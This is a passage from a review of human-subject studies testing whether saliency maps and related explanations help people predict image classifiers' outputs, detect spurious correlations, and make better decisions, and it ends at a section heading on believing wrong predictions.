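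Researchers using this test have to score predictions against the model's output, not the correct answer. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which used the test on a bird classifier, counted a prediction as successful whenever it matched the model's, even if the model had the wrong bird. The test also needs plenty of images that the model gets wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time, someone who correctly names every animal scores 95% without knowing anything about the model.

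Many researchers also hide the maps for the new images, because a map can reveal the model's output. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes an extreme case in which the explainer always marks the top half of the picture when the model detects a bird and the bottom half when it doesn't. Participants could tell the output from such a map without learning anything about what the model responds to.

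Researchers still ask people whether they understand a model, which is easier than testing whether they can predict its output. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate, on a five-point scale, whether each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings can't be checked against a correct answer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected both ratings and predictions from 200 people. In the group with the least accurate explanations, participants predicted 52.5% of outputs correctly, where guessing would give 50%, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

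### Cats and horses

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the test with 64 people who had technical backgrounds. They retrained VGG16, a convolutional network, to detect 20 kinds of object, and deliberately kept its accuracy below the best of the time so that participants would have weaknesses to learn about. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score for a class back through the network, dividing it up at each layer until it reaches the pixels.

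Each participant predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar training images and the network's results on them: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants saw maps beside these examples. Independently of that, half saw the network's numerical scores. Participants earned £0.50 for each correct prediction.

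Participants who saw saliency maps predicted the model's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. If maps had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4.5% of the time, so the evidence for a benefit is fairly weak. The benefit is also small, at less than one extra correct answer in 14. Showing numerical scores made no significant difference, and participants were about equally confident in every group.

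The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to, and the researchers separated features that a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, from general ones, such as background or colour. The first kind made up 83.9% of the lists from people with maps and 54.6% from people without. This shows that people read the maps, but the study didn't measure the maps' fidelity, so it can't establish whether the network relied on those features.

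Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons why noticing features helped people so little in predicting the network's output. A map marks the horse's legs in one photograph, but it doesn't show how far the score would fall if a fence hid them, or whether a clear view of the head would make up for it. Lighting and contrast also affect the output, but a map can't show them because they don't belong to particular pixels. When the network misses a horse, the map is nearly blank because there is little evidence for "horse" to highlight, and the map can't mark what was missing.

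Participants also thought too well of the network. They expected it to be right on 67.3% of the photographs, and it was right on six of the 14. They predicted its correct detections 79.4% of the time, its false alarms 46.9% of the time and its misses only 36.7% of the time. (The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of error, apparently for participants with maps. If so, nearly all of the maps' benefit came on the errors, although the study wasn't designed to compare types of output.)

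### Guessing the wrong label

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) found that saliency maps made people worse at identifying the wrong label a classifier had given a photograph. They showed online workers misclassified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels, told them the correct label, and asked them to pick the classifier's label from five options. Workers in one condition also saw five maps of each photograph: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, and three from a perturbation method that looks for the smallest region sufficient to keep the output stable.

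In the first experiment, workers guessed 73% of the labels correctly with maps and 81% without. However, the two conditions used different photographs, and 36 of the 45 workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in each condition, and no worker took part in more than one condition. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without. The two experiments together involved 150 workers.

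The loss was concentrated in two kinds of classifier error. When the classifier had confused two things that look alike, workers' accuracy in the second experiment fell from 84% without maps to 66% with them. These cases made up 112 of the 200 photographs, enough to account for nearly the whole drop. Accuracy also fell, from 59% to 41%, when the classifier had relied on the setting, for instance by labelling a bathroom without a curtain "shower curtain". When it had based its label on only part of the object, or on a different object in the picture, workers did slightly better with maps, but the difference could be due to chance.

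The way the options were chosen probably contributed to the drop. The four decoys were chosen randomly from the other ImageNet labels, so the classifier's answer was often the only option that resembled the picture. Workers could do well by ignoring the classifier and picking that option, and the maps could only distract them. Shen and Huang don't raise this possibility, but they note that showing all the maps together may have made each less effective. The workers also had no examples to learn from. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding maps can hurt, but weaker evidence about what people could learn from maps with practice.

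In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people predicted whether a model would correctly answer questions about pictures. They were right 57.18% of the time without maps of the model's attention and 56.87% with them. They tended to expect a correct answer whenever the map highlighted a relevant part of the picture, but the model could attend to that part and still be wrong.

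### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Both of the 2020 studies used a single kind of task, so they couldn't show whether maps help in some situations and not in others. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared six explainers in three situations and introduced a score for usefulness that others have since reused:

Utility-K = P( ψ_K(x) = f(x) ) / P( ψ₀(x) = f(x) )

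Here f(x) is the model's output on a new image x, and ψ_K(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied K examples with explanations. In the denominator, ψ₀(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied the same examples without explanations. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and a score below 1 means they made people's predictions worse.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five examples and predicted the model's output on seven new images, so K was 5, 10 and then 15. With Grad-CAM maps of huskies and wolves, they correctly predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of outputs in the three sessions. Without maps, the figures were 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The ratios of accuracy with maps to accuracy without them are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and their average, 1.34, is the overall Utility score.

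The three situations were:

- Huskies and wolves: the classifier was biased and went by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- Leaves: the classifier told apart two plant families whose leaves can't be distinguished by shape, so people had to discover that it used something like the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- Foxes: a standard ImageNet classifier, ResNet50, often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and people had to work out when.

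On the animal images, the classifier was wrong half the time, so a participant who always named the correct species would score only 50%. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 participants online and kept the 723 who passed checks on attention and comprehension, about 30 per group. One group saw a control map that marked whatever stands out visually in an image, without using the classifier. If that map had helped, the benefit of real maps might have come from people looking harder.

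| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

(Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Occlusion covers one patch at a time.)

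Maps clearly helped with the biased classifier, where Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad all gave statistically significant improvements over having no map. The benefit was smaller on leaves, where the improvement was significant for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. No method helped on foxes.

Plain gradients tied for worst on huskies and tied for best on leaves. Colin and colleagues suspect that the size of the feature explains the difference. Grad-CAM highlights coarse regions, which suits a snowy background but can't show the veins of a leaf. Plain gradients pick out fine lines but break a large area of snow into scattered specks. If this is right, someone choosing an explainer would need to know roughly which features the model uses before seeing the explanation.

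### Wrong maps and maps people can't use

A saliency map may fail to help people predict a model's output because it misdescribes the model, or because people can't work out how to use an accurate map. These problems need different remedies, but they are hard to tell apart with a real classifier because nobody knows what the correct map is.

Im and colleagues dealt with this by designing "oracle" maps by hand to point to the answer. They recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience and gave them two tasks about models that detect trains and buses. In one, participants chose which of two models was more likely to be right about an image. In the other, they predicted whether a model's output would change after part of the image was blurred. Some participants saw maps only on the 32 examples they studied, and others also saw them on the 12 test questions.

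| Maps | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

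None of the differences from the group without maps was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with about six people per group and margins of error around ten percentage points, the study could easily have missed a useful benefit.

In the model-choice task, the oracle maps followed simple rules. When a model detected a train or bus, its map marked a vehicle, or some rectangular region if there was no vehicle. Otherwise, its map marked some other object. The difference between the two maps therefore always indicated the right answer, but participants who saw the maps still got about a quarter of the questions wrong because they hadn't worked out the rules.

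Participants' written comments about the models gave mixed evidence on whether maps helped. One of the two models had learned from mislabelled photographs and really detected cars. Of the people with oracle maps, 41.7% mentioned its trouble with cars, compared with 16.7% of those without maps. But on the blur task, 83.3% of people without maps noticed that blurring never changed a "no train or bus" output, compared with 12.5% of those with Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad maps. The groups are tiny, but studying each map closely may have kept people from seeing a simple pattern across images.

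An oracle map is built to signal an answer, not to describe a model accurately. Baer and colleagues separated these two functions more cleanly by inventing the model as well. Their participants saw wiggly curves, each with a peak or a valley added at a random place, and the simulated AI classified each curve by which one it had. Random bumps of similar size made the added peak or valley hard to spot. The researchers highlighted part of the curve to indicate where it was, and they controlled how much of the highlight fell in the right place.

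| Share of the highlight in the right place | Outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People predicted the AI's outputs less well when the map was wrong, as the lower rows show. With 70% or 55% of the highlight in the right place, nobody predicted more than 75% of outputs. The difference between the 100% and 85% groups could be chance. Even with perfectly placed highlights (top row), only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of outputs, and many of the rest were close to guessing. Across all four groups, 23 people described the AI's rule only in terms of the highlighting and never mentioned the curve underneath.

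People needed an accurate map to do well in this task, but for more than half of them it wasn't enough. The results suggest that improving the maps' fidelity alone would still leave many people unable to predict the AI's output well. However, the task was artificial, with a single rule and no real explainer, and every group saw highlights, so the experiment couldn't test whether a misplaced highlight is worse than none. Prediction is also an imperfect measure of understanding, since only 12 of the 23 best predictors could name the peaks and valleys as the pattern the AI used.

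### Trust, satisfaction and ability

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME on what people felt and what they could do. Each of the 166 participants, all graduates in information and communication technology, saw only one kind of map. In each of 12 rounds, they looked at three photographs of one ImageNet class, each with its map. They then estimated what percentage of that class ResNet50 classified correctly, and predicted which of six further photographs it would get right.

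Trust and satisfaction were about the same for all three methods, but people's ability to predict the classifier's behavior differed slightly. Their estimates of its accuracy were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, about 20 with Guided Backpropagation, and about 21 with LIME. They made wrong predictions on 37% of the photographs with Grad-CAM and about 40% with LIME. The error rate with Guided Backpropagation fell in between and was not significantly different from either.

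Participants trusted Guided Backpropagation's maps as much as the others, which is worrying because its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the whole network. Participants had no way to see that from the maps. After the instructions and two practice rounds, 96% agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use saliency maps to evaluate a classifier, but participants then got well over a third of the predictions wrong.

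Grad-CAM's lead may partly reflect how the maps were displayed. Following common practice for each method, the researchers showed Grad-CAM's maps over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's over a faint one and Guided Backpropagation's over none. Participants always saw the original photograph above the map, but those with Grad-CAM could match the two more easily. The study also had no group without maps, so its results can be used to rank the three methods but not to establish that any of them helped.

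### Where the model looks and what it does there

A common reply to these results is that better algorithms won't fix the limit Müller pointed out, which is that a map shows which parts of an image the model uses but not how it uses them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of two maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so the explanation for the right answer would serve equally well for an absurd one. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) makes a similar point about bird classifiers, whose maps tend to mark the head or upper body regardless of species.

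The argument fits the pattern of results fairly well. People can identify the feature from its location if a map highlights the snow behind a wolf. But if it highlights a fox's ears, they still don't know whether the classifier responds to the ears' size, shape or colour, and both species have ears in the same place. The argument could also explain why maps didn't help in Shen and Huang's experiments when the classifier had confused things that look alike, since highlighting the object doesn't help people choose between look-alike labels.

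Colin and colleagues tested the idea by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using a computed score meant to approximate human judgement. The similarity was 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, depending on the explainer, and 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. Across all the methods and datasets, maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike. Integrated Gradients was an exception on leaves, where the regions it highlighted had a similarity of 0.41, as high as any of the fox scores, but its maps still helped significantly. The three datasets also differ in many other ways, such as the classifier and how much people already know about the subject, so similarity may not be the cause.

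A more direct test is to give people the missing information. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that cuts a class's images into crops, finds patterns of activity inside the network that recur across the crops, and treats each pattern as a "concept". It shows people the crops that best match each concept, such as a chainsaw's engine or blade, and a separate map of where the concept appears in a given image. The method requires access to the network's internals.

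Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT in the same three situations. On huskies and wolves it scored 1.53, well above Grad-CAM's 1.34, and people correctly predicted more than 90% of the outputs in every session. On leaves it scored 1.15, barely above the best saliency maps at 1.13. On foxes it scored 0.87, lower than with no explanation.

The husky result is good evidence that showing people what the model responds to can help them. The fox result is a problem for the argument, because the missing "what" was supposed to explain the fox case. CRAFT's concepts may have been too coarse to capture the difference between two kinds of fox. The classifier's mistakes on foxes may also follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples, in which case no explanation would pass this test. Baer and colleagues' experiment points to a further obstacle, since many people didn't find the "what" even though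 it was visible under the highlight as either a peak or a valley.

*ConEx* (2026), a paper on adding concepts to saliency maps, included a study in which people saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the best match from five candidate concepts of the same class. Success at this task shows that people can recognise a concept, but not that they can use it to predict what the model does with a new image.

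## Whether saliency maps help people find a model's faults

A model can be right for a bad reason. If every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow and no husky does, a classifier can separate the two by detecting snow. The link between snow and "wolf" is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes an animal a wolf. The classifier will mistake a husky in snow for a wolf, but accuracy figures won't reveal this fault if the test photographs have the same pattern as the training data. A saliency map could reveal it by highlighting the snow instead of the animal.

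### Huskies in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues built this classifier to test LIME. They trained a simple model on 20 photographs, using visual features from the Inception network, and confirmed on 60 more that it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky in snow, labelled "wolf", and a wolf without snow, labelled "husky". The students answered questions about the classifier, then answered them again after seeing the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations.

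| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no group that answered twice without explanations, so some of it may have come from a second look at the photographs. The study also had no classifier without the fault, so the results can't show whether LIME's explanations helped students recognize a bad model or made them warier of every model. The fault was also easy to find, since almost half of the students had named the snow without any help.

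Another experiment in the same paper used two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The first had learned to use message headers and authors' names, and scored 94.0% on held-out posts from the same collection. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many of those features, scored 88.6%. On web pages about religion, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning looked at explanations of six posts and were good at picking the classifier that would do better in the real world, even though the other had the higher held-out score. Other workers improved the worse classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant, in about 11 minutes of work over three rounds.

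People may find a model's faults more easily in text than in images, because a highlighted word is itself the feature, while a highlighted patch of a photograph doesn't show what in the patch the model responds to. For example, anyone can see that an author's surname is poor evidence of atheism.

### Is this model ready for sale?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, compared several kinds of fault. Their 54 participants, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, played the part of a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for customers. The models were versions of ResNet-50 trained to recognise ten breeds:

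- A sound model.
- A model with a spurious correlation. In its training photographs each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a road for pugs, and participants saw it working on photographs with the same backgrounds.
- A model trained on random labels.
- A model whose last layer had been reset to random weights.
- The sound model applied to breeds it had never seen.

Participants rejected the last three, with median ratings of 1 or 2 for the model trained on random labels. But they did so mainly because they could see the labels were wrong, and they seldom mentioned the maps. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might not reject such models in a task where they can't judge the labels themselves.

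The spurious correlation was a better test of the maps, because the matching backgrounds presumably kept most of the labels correct. These are the median ratings:

| Model | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious correlation | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, people gave the faulty model clearly lower ratings, although some would still have sold it. With Integrated Gradients, they didn't distinguish between the two models, and the faulty one's average rating was slightly higher (3.05 against 2.81). For every kind of map, most participants said the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected, so many saw the problem without being sure it mattered.

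Every participant had maps, so the study can't show how much the maps contributed. People might have become suspicious just from seeing a row of beagles in front of the same canyon.

Adebayo and colleagues also checked whether the maps contained any sign of each fault, using a small network that told birds from dogs. When all the birds had a sky behind them and all the dogs a bamboo forest, the maps highlighted the background. The maps gave little sign of mislabelled training images. The researchers gave 10% of the images the wrong label and compared the map for each of these images with the map from a network that had learned the right label. On a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99. This makes sense because a network that has learned to call a particular dog a bird still uses the pixels of the dog.

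Unfamiliar inputs gave a similar result. Maps of a picture of clothing often looked much the same whether the network had learned to classify clothes or handwritten digits, even though most methods ranked the pixels in nearly unrelated orders for the two networks. A person would probably see the outline of a shirt in both maps.

### Faults that nobody suspects

In the snow and canyon examples, the fault was present in the images that people examined. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when people don't know what to look for. They had 200 participants rate dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. They warned one group that the model might rely on spurious signals, and showed some people only the model's predictions.

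Besides SmoothGrad, they tested two explanations that are not saliency maps. One lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The other is TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user picks a concept, such as "striped", and collects example images of it. A linear classifier finds the direction inside the network that separates those examples from other images. TCAV then measures how sensitive the score for a class, such as "zebra", is to movement in that direction.

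| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

(The figures are medians.)

Without a warning, SmoothGrad's maps lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. The effect was statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so people had become undecided and had not rejected the model. With a warning the medians were the same and the effect was not significant. Only warned participants with TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV has an advantage here, because someone must already have thought of the suspicious concept in order to test it. (Been Kim, who developed TCAV, is also an author of this study.)

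The paper concludes that none of the methods was effective for people who had not been warned. This conclusion is fair if the aim is to stop a bad model from being sold. But a tester who moves from approval to doubt might still order more tests, which would be useful.

An example from the same paper shows why an unsuspected fault is hard to see. The researchers trained a network to sort X-rays of hands into five age groups, and added a hospital's tag, "MGH", to the training X-rays of children before puberty. To discover from a map that the network relies on the tag, an engineer has to examine an X-ray that has the tag, ask for the map of the "pre-puberty" score, and recognise the bright tag as a problem. An engineer who suspects the tag can do all this deliberately, but one who doesn't will mostly look at X-rays where there is no tag to highlight.

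Chance strongly affects whether an engineer finds the fault. If 2% of the images contain the signal and the engineer looks at 20 maps chosen at random, the probability that none of them is for an image with the signal is 0.98²⁰, or about two in three.

Maps of X-rays without a tag might still contain a clue that a network is faulty. For three of the four methods, the faulty network's maps of these X-rays were only weakly similar to a sound network's maps of the same X-rays (0.35 to 0.39). But an engineer usually has no sound network to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score explainers on how well they reveal spurious signals that nobody has named in advance, and argues that some explainers may be effective. However, a person may not notice a measurable difference between two sets of explanations.

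### False alarms

Even if the engineer comes across a tagged X-ray, a bright tag on its map is weak evidence of a fault. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of tagged images with a reference map in which only the tag was bright, both for networks that relied on the tag and for networks that did not.

| Method | X-rays, faulty network | X-rays, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
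|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The fault-free network should have scored much lower than the faulty one. But on photographs of dogs the difference almost disappeared, and with plain gradients the fault-free network's maps matched the reference slightly better than the faulty network's.

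The maps also failed to reveal some faults. When the signal was a blurred background instead of a tag, the faulty network's maps of X-rays scored no higher than 0.21 against the correct reference, so even an engineer who suspected the blur would have found little to confirm it.

The researchers had a more reliable way than maps to tell sound networks from faulty ones. They added the signal to images that lacked it and counted how often the output switched to the associated class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time. Anyone with black-box access can run this check once they suspect a particular feature. Maps would therefore be most valuable for suggesting features that nobody had thought of, but the evidence for maps is weakest for this use.

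Software could also propose candidate concepts, for instance by cutting images into segments and testing each kind of segment. In the 2022 experiments, automatic segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the blur.

### Captions on photographs

Kim and colleagues had found earlier that people misread saliency maps even when they knew the two features involved, a picture and its caption. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption on each, and made four versions of the training set. The captions were always correct in one version, always random words in another, and sometimes random in the other two. They trained a network on each version and tested it on pictures without captions. A network whose accuracy stayed high was relying mainly on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the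 caption.

The researchers showed 50 online workers Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps from the two extreme networks. For each set of four pictures, workers rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the model, and how confident they felt. They rated the right feature higher 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

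When the captions had always been correct, workers judged that the network relied mostly on the word "cab", but it relied mostly on the picture. This mistake resembles the false alarms with hospital tags. Part of the reason may be that printed letters have sharp edges, which some methods tend to highlight whatever the network has learned. Whenever maps from one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, maps from the other did not.

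*Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes a similar experiment with prompts in place of human participants. The more important feature was identified in 71.67% of cases with Grad-CAM, 65.83% with Integrated Gradients and 98.33% with the paper's own method, which combines heat maps with concepts. These figures aren't comparable with the 52%, because the judges were different. The 98.33% is also less impressive than it looks, because the method shows how much each concept contributed as a number, which is close to giving the answer.

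The caption results seem to conflict with the husky study and with Colin and colleagues' biased classifier, where maps helped people predict the output. One difference is that in both of those cases the model did rely on the background, and participants did not also have to judge a sound model. A map that tends to make people suspicious will do well in such a test. The caption study required people to recognise when a network was not using a suspicious feature.

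### What developers do with maps

Unlike participants in these experiments, developers are not looking for a single planted fault. For *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Sun, Gao and colleagues interviewed five people who build image classifiers professionally. All five used saliency maps to look for cases where the model relied on something unreasonable, and one called such visualisations a clear path towards understanding how to improve a model.

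They also described the work as exhausting. One developer, whose classifier had more than 4,000 classes, could check only a few major ones. Another usually had time to look only at images the model had got wrong. This is a sensible way to save time, but it would miss many spurious correlations, because a shortcut such as snow gives the right answer on most of the images where the model uses it.

Finding a strange map didn't help developers much either. One compared judging a model by selected maps to "cherry picking", because there was no way to know whether a few odd cases were a pattern or noise. Another had seen totally unreasonable maps for the model's mistakes but still couldn't work out how to fix the mistakes.

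Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, studied how practitioners search for bugs in image classifiers. As Müller reports, maps helped practitioners form and test ideas about which features a model used, and showed them that a model could have a bug even when its answers were right. But after finding an apparent problem in a few examples, they tended to stop searching for others. They also tended to assume that highlighted features were relevant in correctly classified images and irrelevant in misclassified ones. Balayn and colleagues concluded that developers need interfaces that guide the search and offer several kinds of explanation.

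The same problem occurs with tabular data. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a study in which Kaur and colleagues gave people census data after replacing the age of 10% of high earners with the average, 38. Only 4 of the 11 people who had explanations from SHAP or a generalised additive model mentioned the fault. The 2022 paper used simulated users to show that both kinds of explanation contained enough information to detect the fault, but not when the simulated user saw only a few records at a time, because a single explanation can't show that many people have the same age.

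Sun and colleagues tried to solve this with a tool called DeepFuse, which makes maps for a whole set of images. A separate network identifies the objects in the bright areas, and the tool lists them by frequency. A developer can then see that a gender classifier often relies on neckties, for example, instead of guessing from a few images. The developer marks the areas the classifier should have used, and the tool retrains it to match. In a two-day study with 12 experienced engineers, every participant produced a more accurate model than existing techniques did.

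Counting objects addresses the complaint about cherry picking, and it could reveal a feature the developer hadn't suspected. However, the separate network recognises only 80 kinds of everyday object, so the list would not include a hospital tag or a blurred background. The study also counted better-placed maps as a success, but the retraining directly rewards the classifier for producing them, so the gain in accuracy is the more convincing result.

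## Whether saliency maps help people make better decisions

Most people who use an image classifier at work use it to help them decide something about the image, such as whether a retina is diseased. In these image-focused tasks, a saliency map is useful if people who see it decide correctly more often, even if they learn nothing about the model.

A complete test measures the accuracy of:

- a person alone
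- the model alone
- a person who sees the model's answer
- a person who sees the model's answer and a map

A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The prediction raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and adding the map raised it by another 0.8, which was not statistically significant. Comparing surgeons who had both with surgeons who had neither would wrongly credit the map with the whole six-point gain. The right baseline for a map is therefore a person who already sees the model's prediction, because then only the map changes.

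Comparing the decisions of people who use a model and its saliency maps with those of people working alone shows whether the model and maps together help, while comparing their decisions with the model's own output shows whether the people add anything to it.

Even with the right baseline, a map can make people more accurate without making them better at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 80% of images, and people accept 85% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They decide correctly on 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 76% of images. If a map makes them accept ten percentage points more of both kinds, the figure rises to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82%, only because they agree with the model more often. The same change would not affect their accuracy if the model were right half the time, and would reduce it if the model were right less often.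 Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called over-reliance, and readers can see it only when researchers report results separately for right and wrong outputs.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. The classifier was ResNet-34, a convolutional network that labels about 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. One experiment used all kinds of ImageNet photographs, and the other used only photographs of dogs, from 120 breeds.

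Everyone saw the photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, along with a short definition of the label and three typical photographs of that class. One group saw nothing else. Each of the other groups saw one of these as well:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation (EP), which searches for the set of pixels that gives the class its highest score
- a control map of the most prominent object, made without the classifier
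- nearest examples, the three training photographs with the predicted label that were most similar to the input in the network's internal representation

Each person judged 30 photographs. The classifier had labelled a third correctly and a third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel them.

| Shown with the confidence score | ImageNet | Dogs |
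|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| EP | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Control map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Nearest examples | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people shown nearest examples did best, and their lead over the Grad-CAM and control groups was statistically significant. Results did not differ significantly among the three kinds of map. Since the control map contains no information about the classifier, any help from the maps may have come from highlighting the object rather than explaining the label.

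On dog images, people with EP maps or nearest examples did significantly worse than people with only the confidence score. People with Grad-CAM maps scored about one point lower than the confidence-only group, which could be chance. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. Every group scored lower than that on dogs, so people often relied too much on the labels even without an explanation.

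Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be on a realistic mix of unaltered photographs, by weighting each type of photograph by how often it occurs. Their baseline for the model alone accepted a label when its confidence score was above a threshold. On ImageNet, this baseline was right 80.79% of the time, while people shown confidence scores were right 84.79% of the time and people shown the best heat map were right 88.77% of the time. About half of the improvement over the model alone came with the heat map.

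The rule was right 81.14% of the time on dog images. People shown confidence scores did worse, with or without heat maps, and the paper gives 76.45% as the comparison. Only people shown the nearest examples did better than the rule, at 82.88%.

The paper's summary states that maps hurt people's performance on dogs "compared to AI alone", but people without maps also did worse than the model. The comparison therefore mostly shows that lay people who don't know dog breeds make a good dog classifier worse. The evidence that explanations themselves do harm is the drop of about five points with EP maps and nearest examples in the table, which includes the adversarial images.

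On adversarial ImageNet images, people shown nearest examples were right 75.07% of the time, about four points more than people shown only the confidence score, and those shown saliency maps did at least as well as the score-only group. On adversarial dog images, people did best with the score alone, and adding any explanation tended to make them accept the wrong label.

A likely reason is how much people already know about the subject. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the nearest examples showed lorikeets, whose blue and orange pattern is clearly different from the bee-eater's. A Grad-CAM map usually marks the main object whether the label is right or wrong. With dogs, the nearest examples often showed a breed that a lay person couldn't tell from the one in the photograph, and the map marked a large part of the body rather than a distinctive feature.

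Another ImageNet experiment tested 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who saw nearest examples were right 76.67% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM were right 68.00% of the time. The difference is in the same direction as in the main study, but the groups were so small that one or two people could account for much of it.

### Believing wrong predictions

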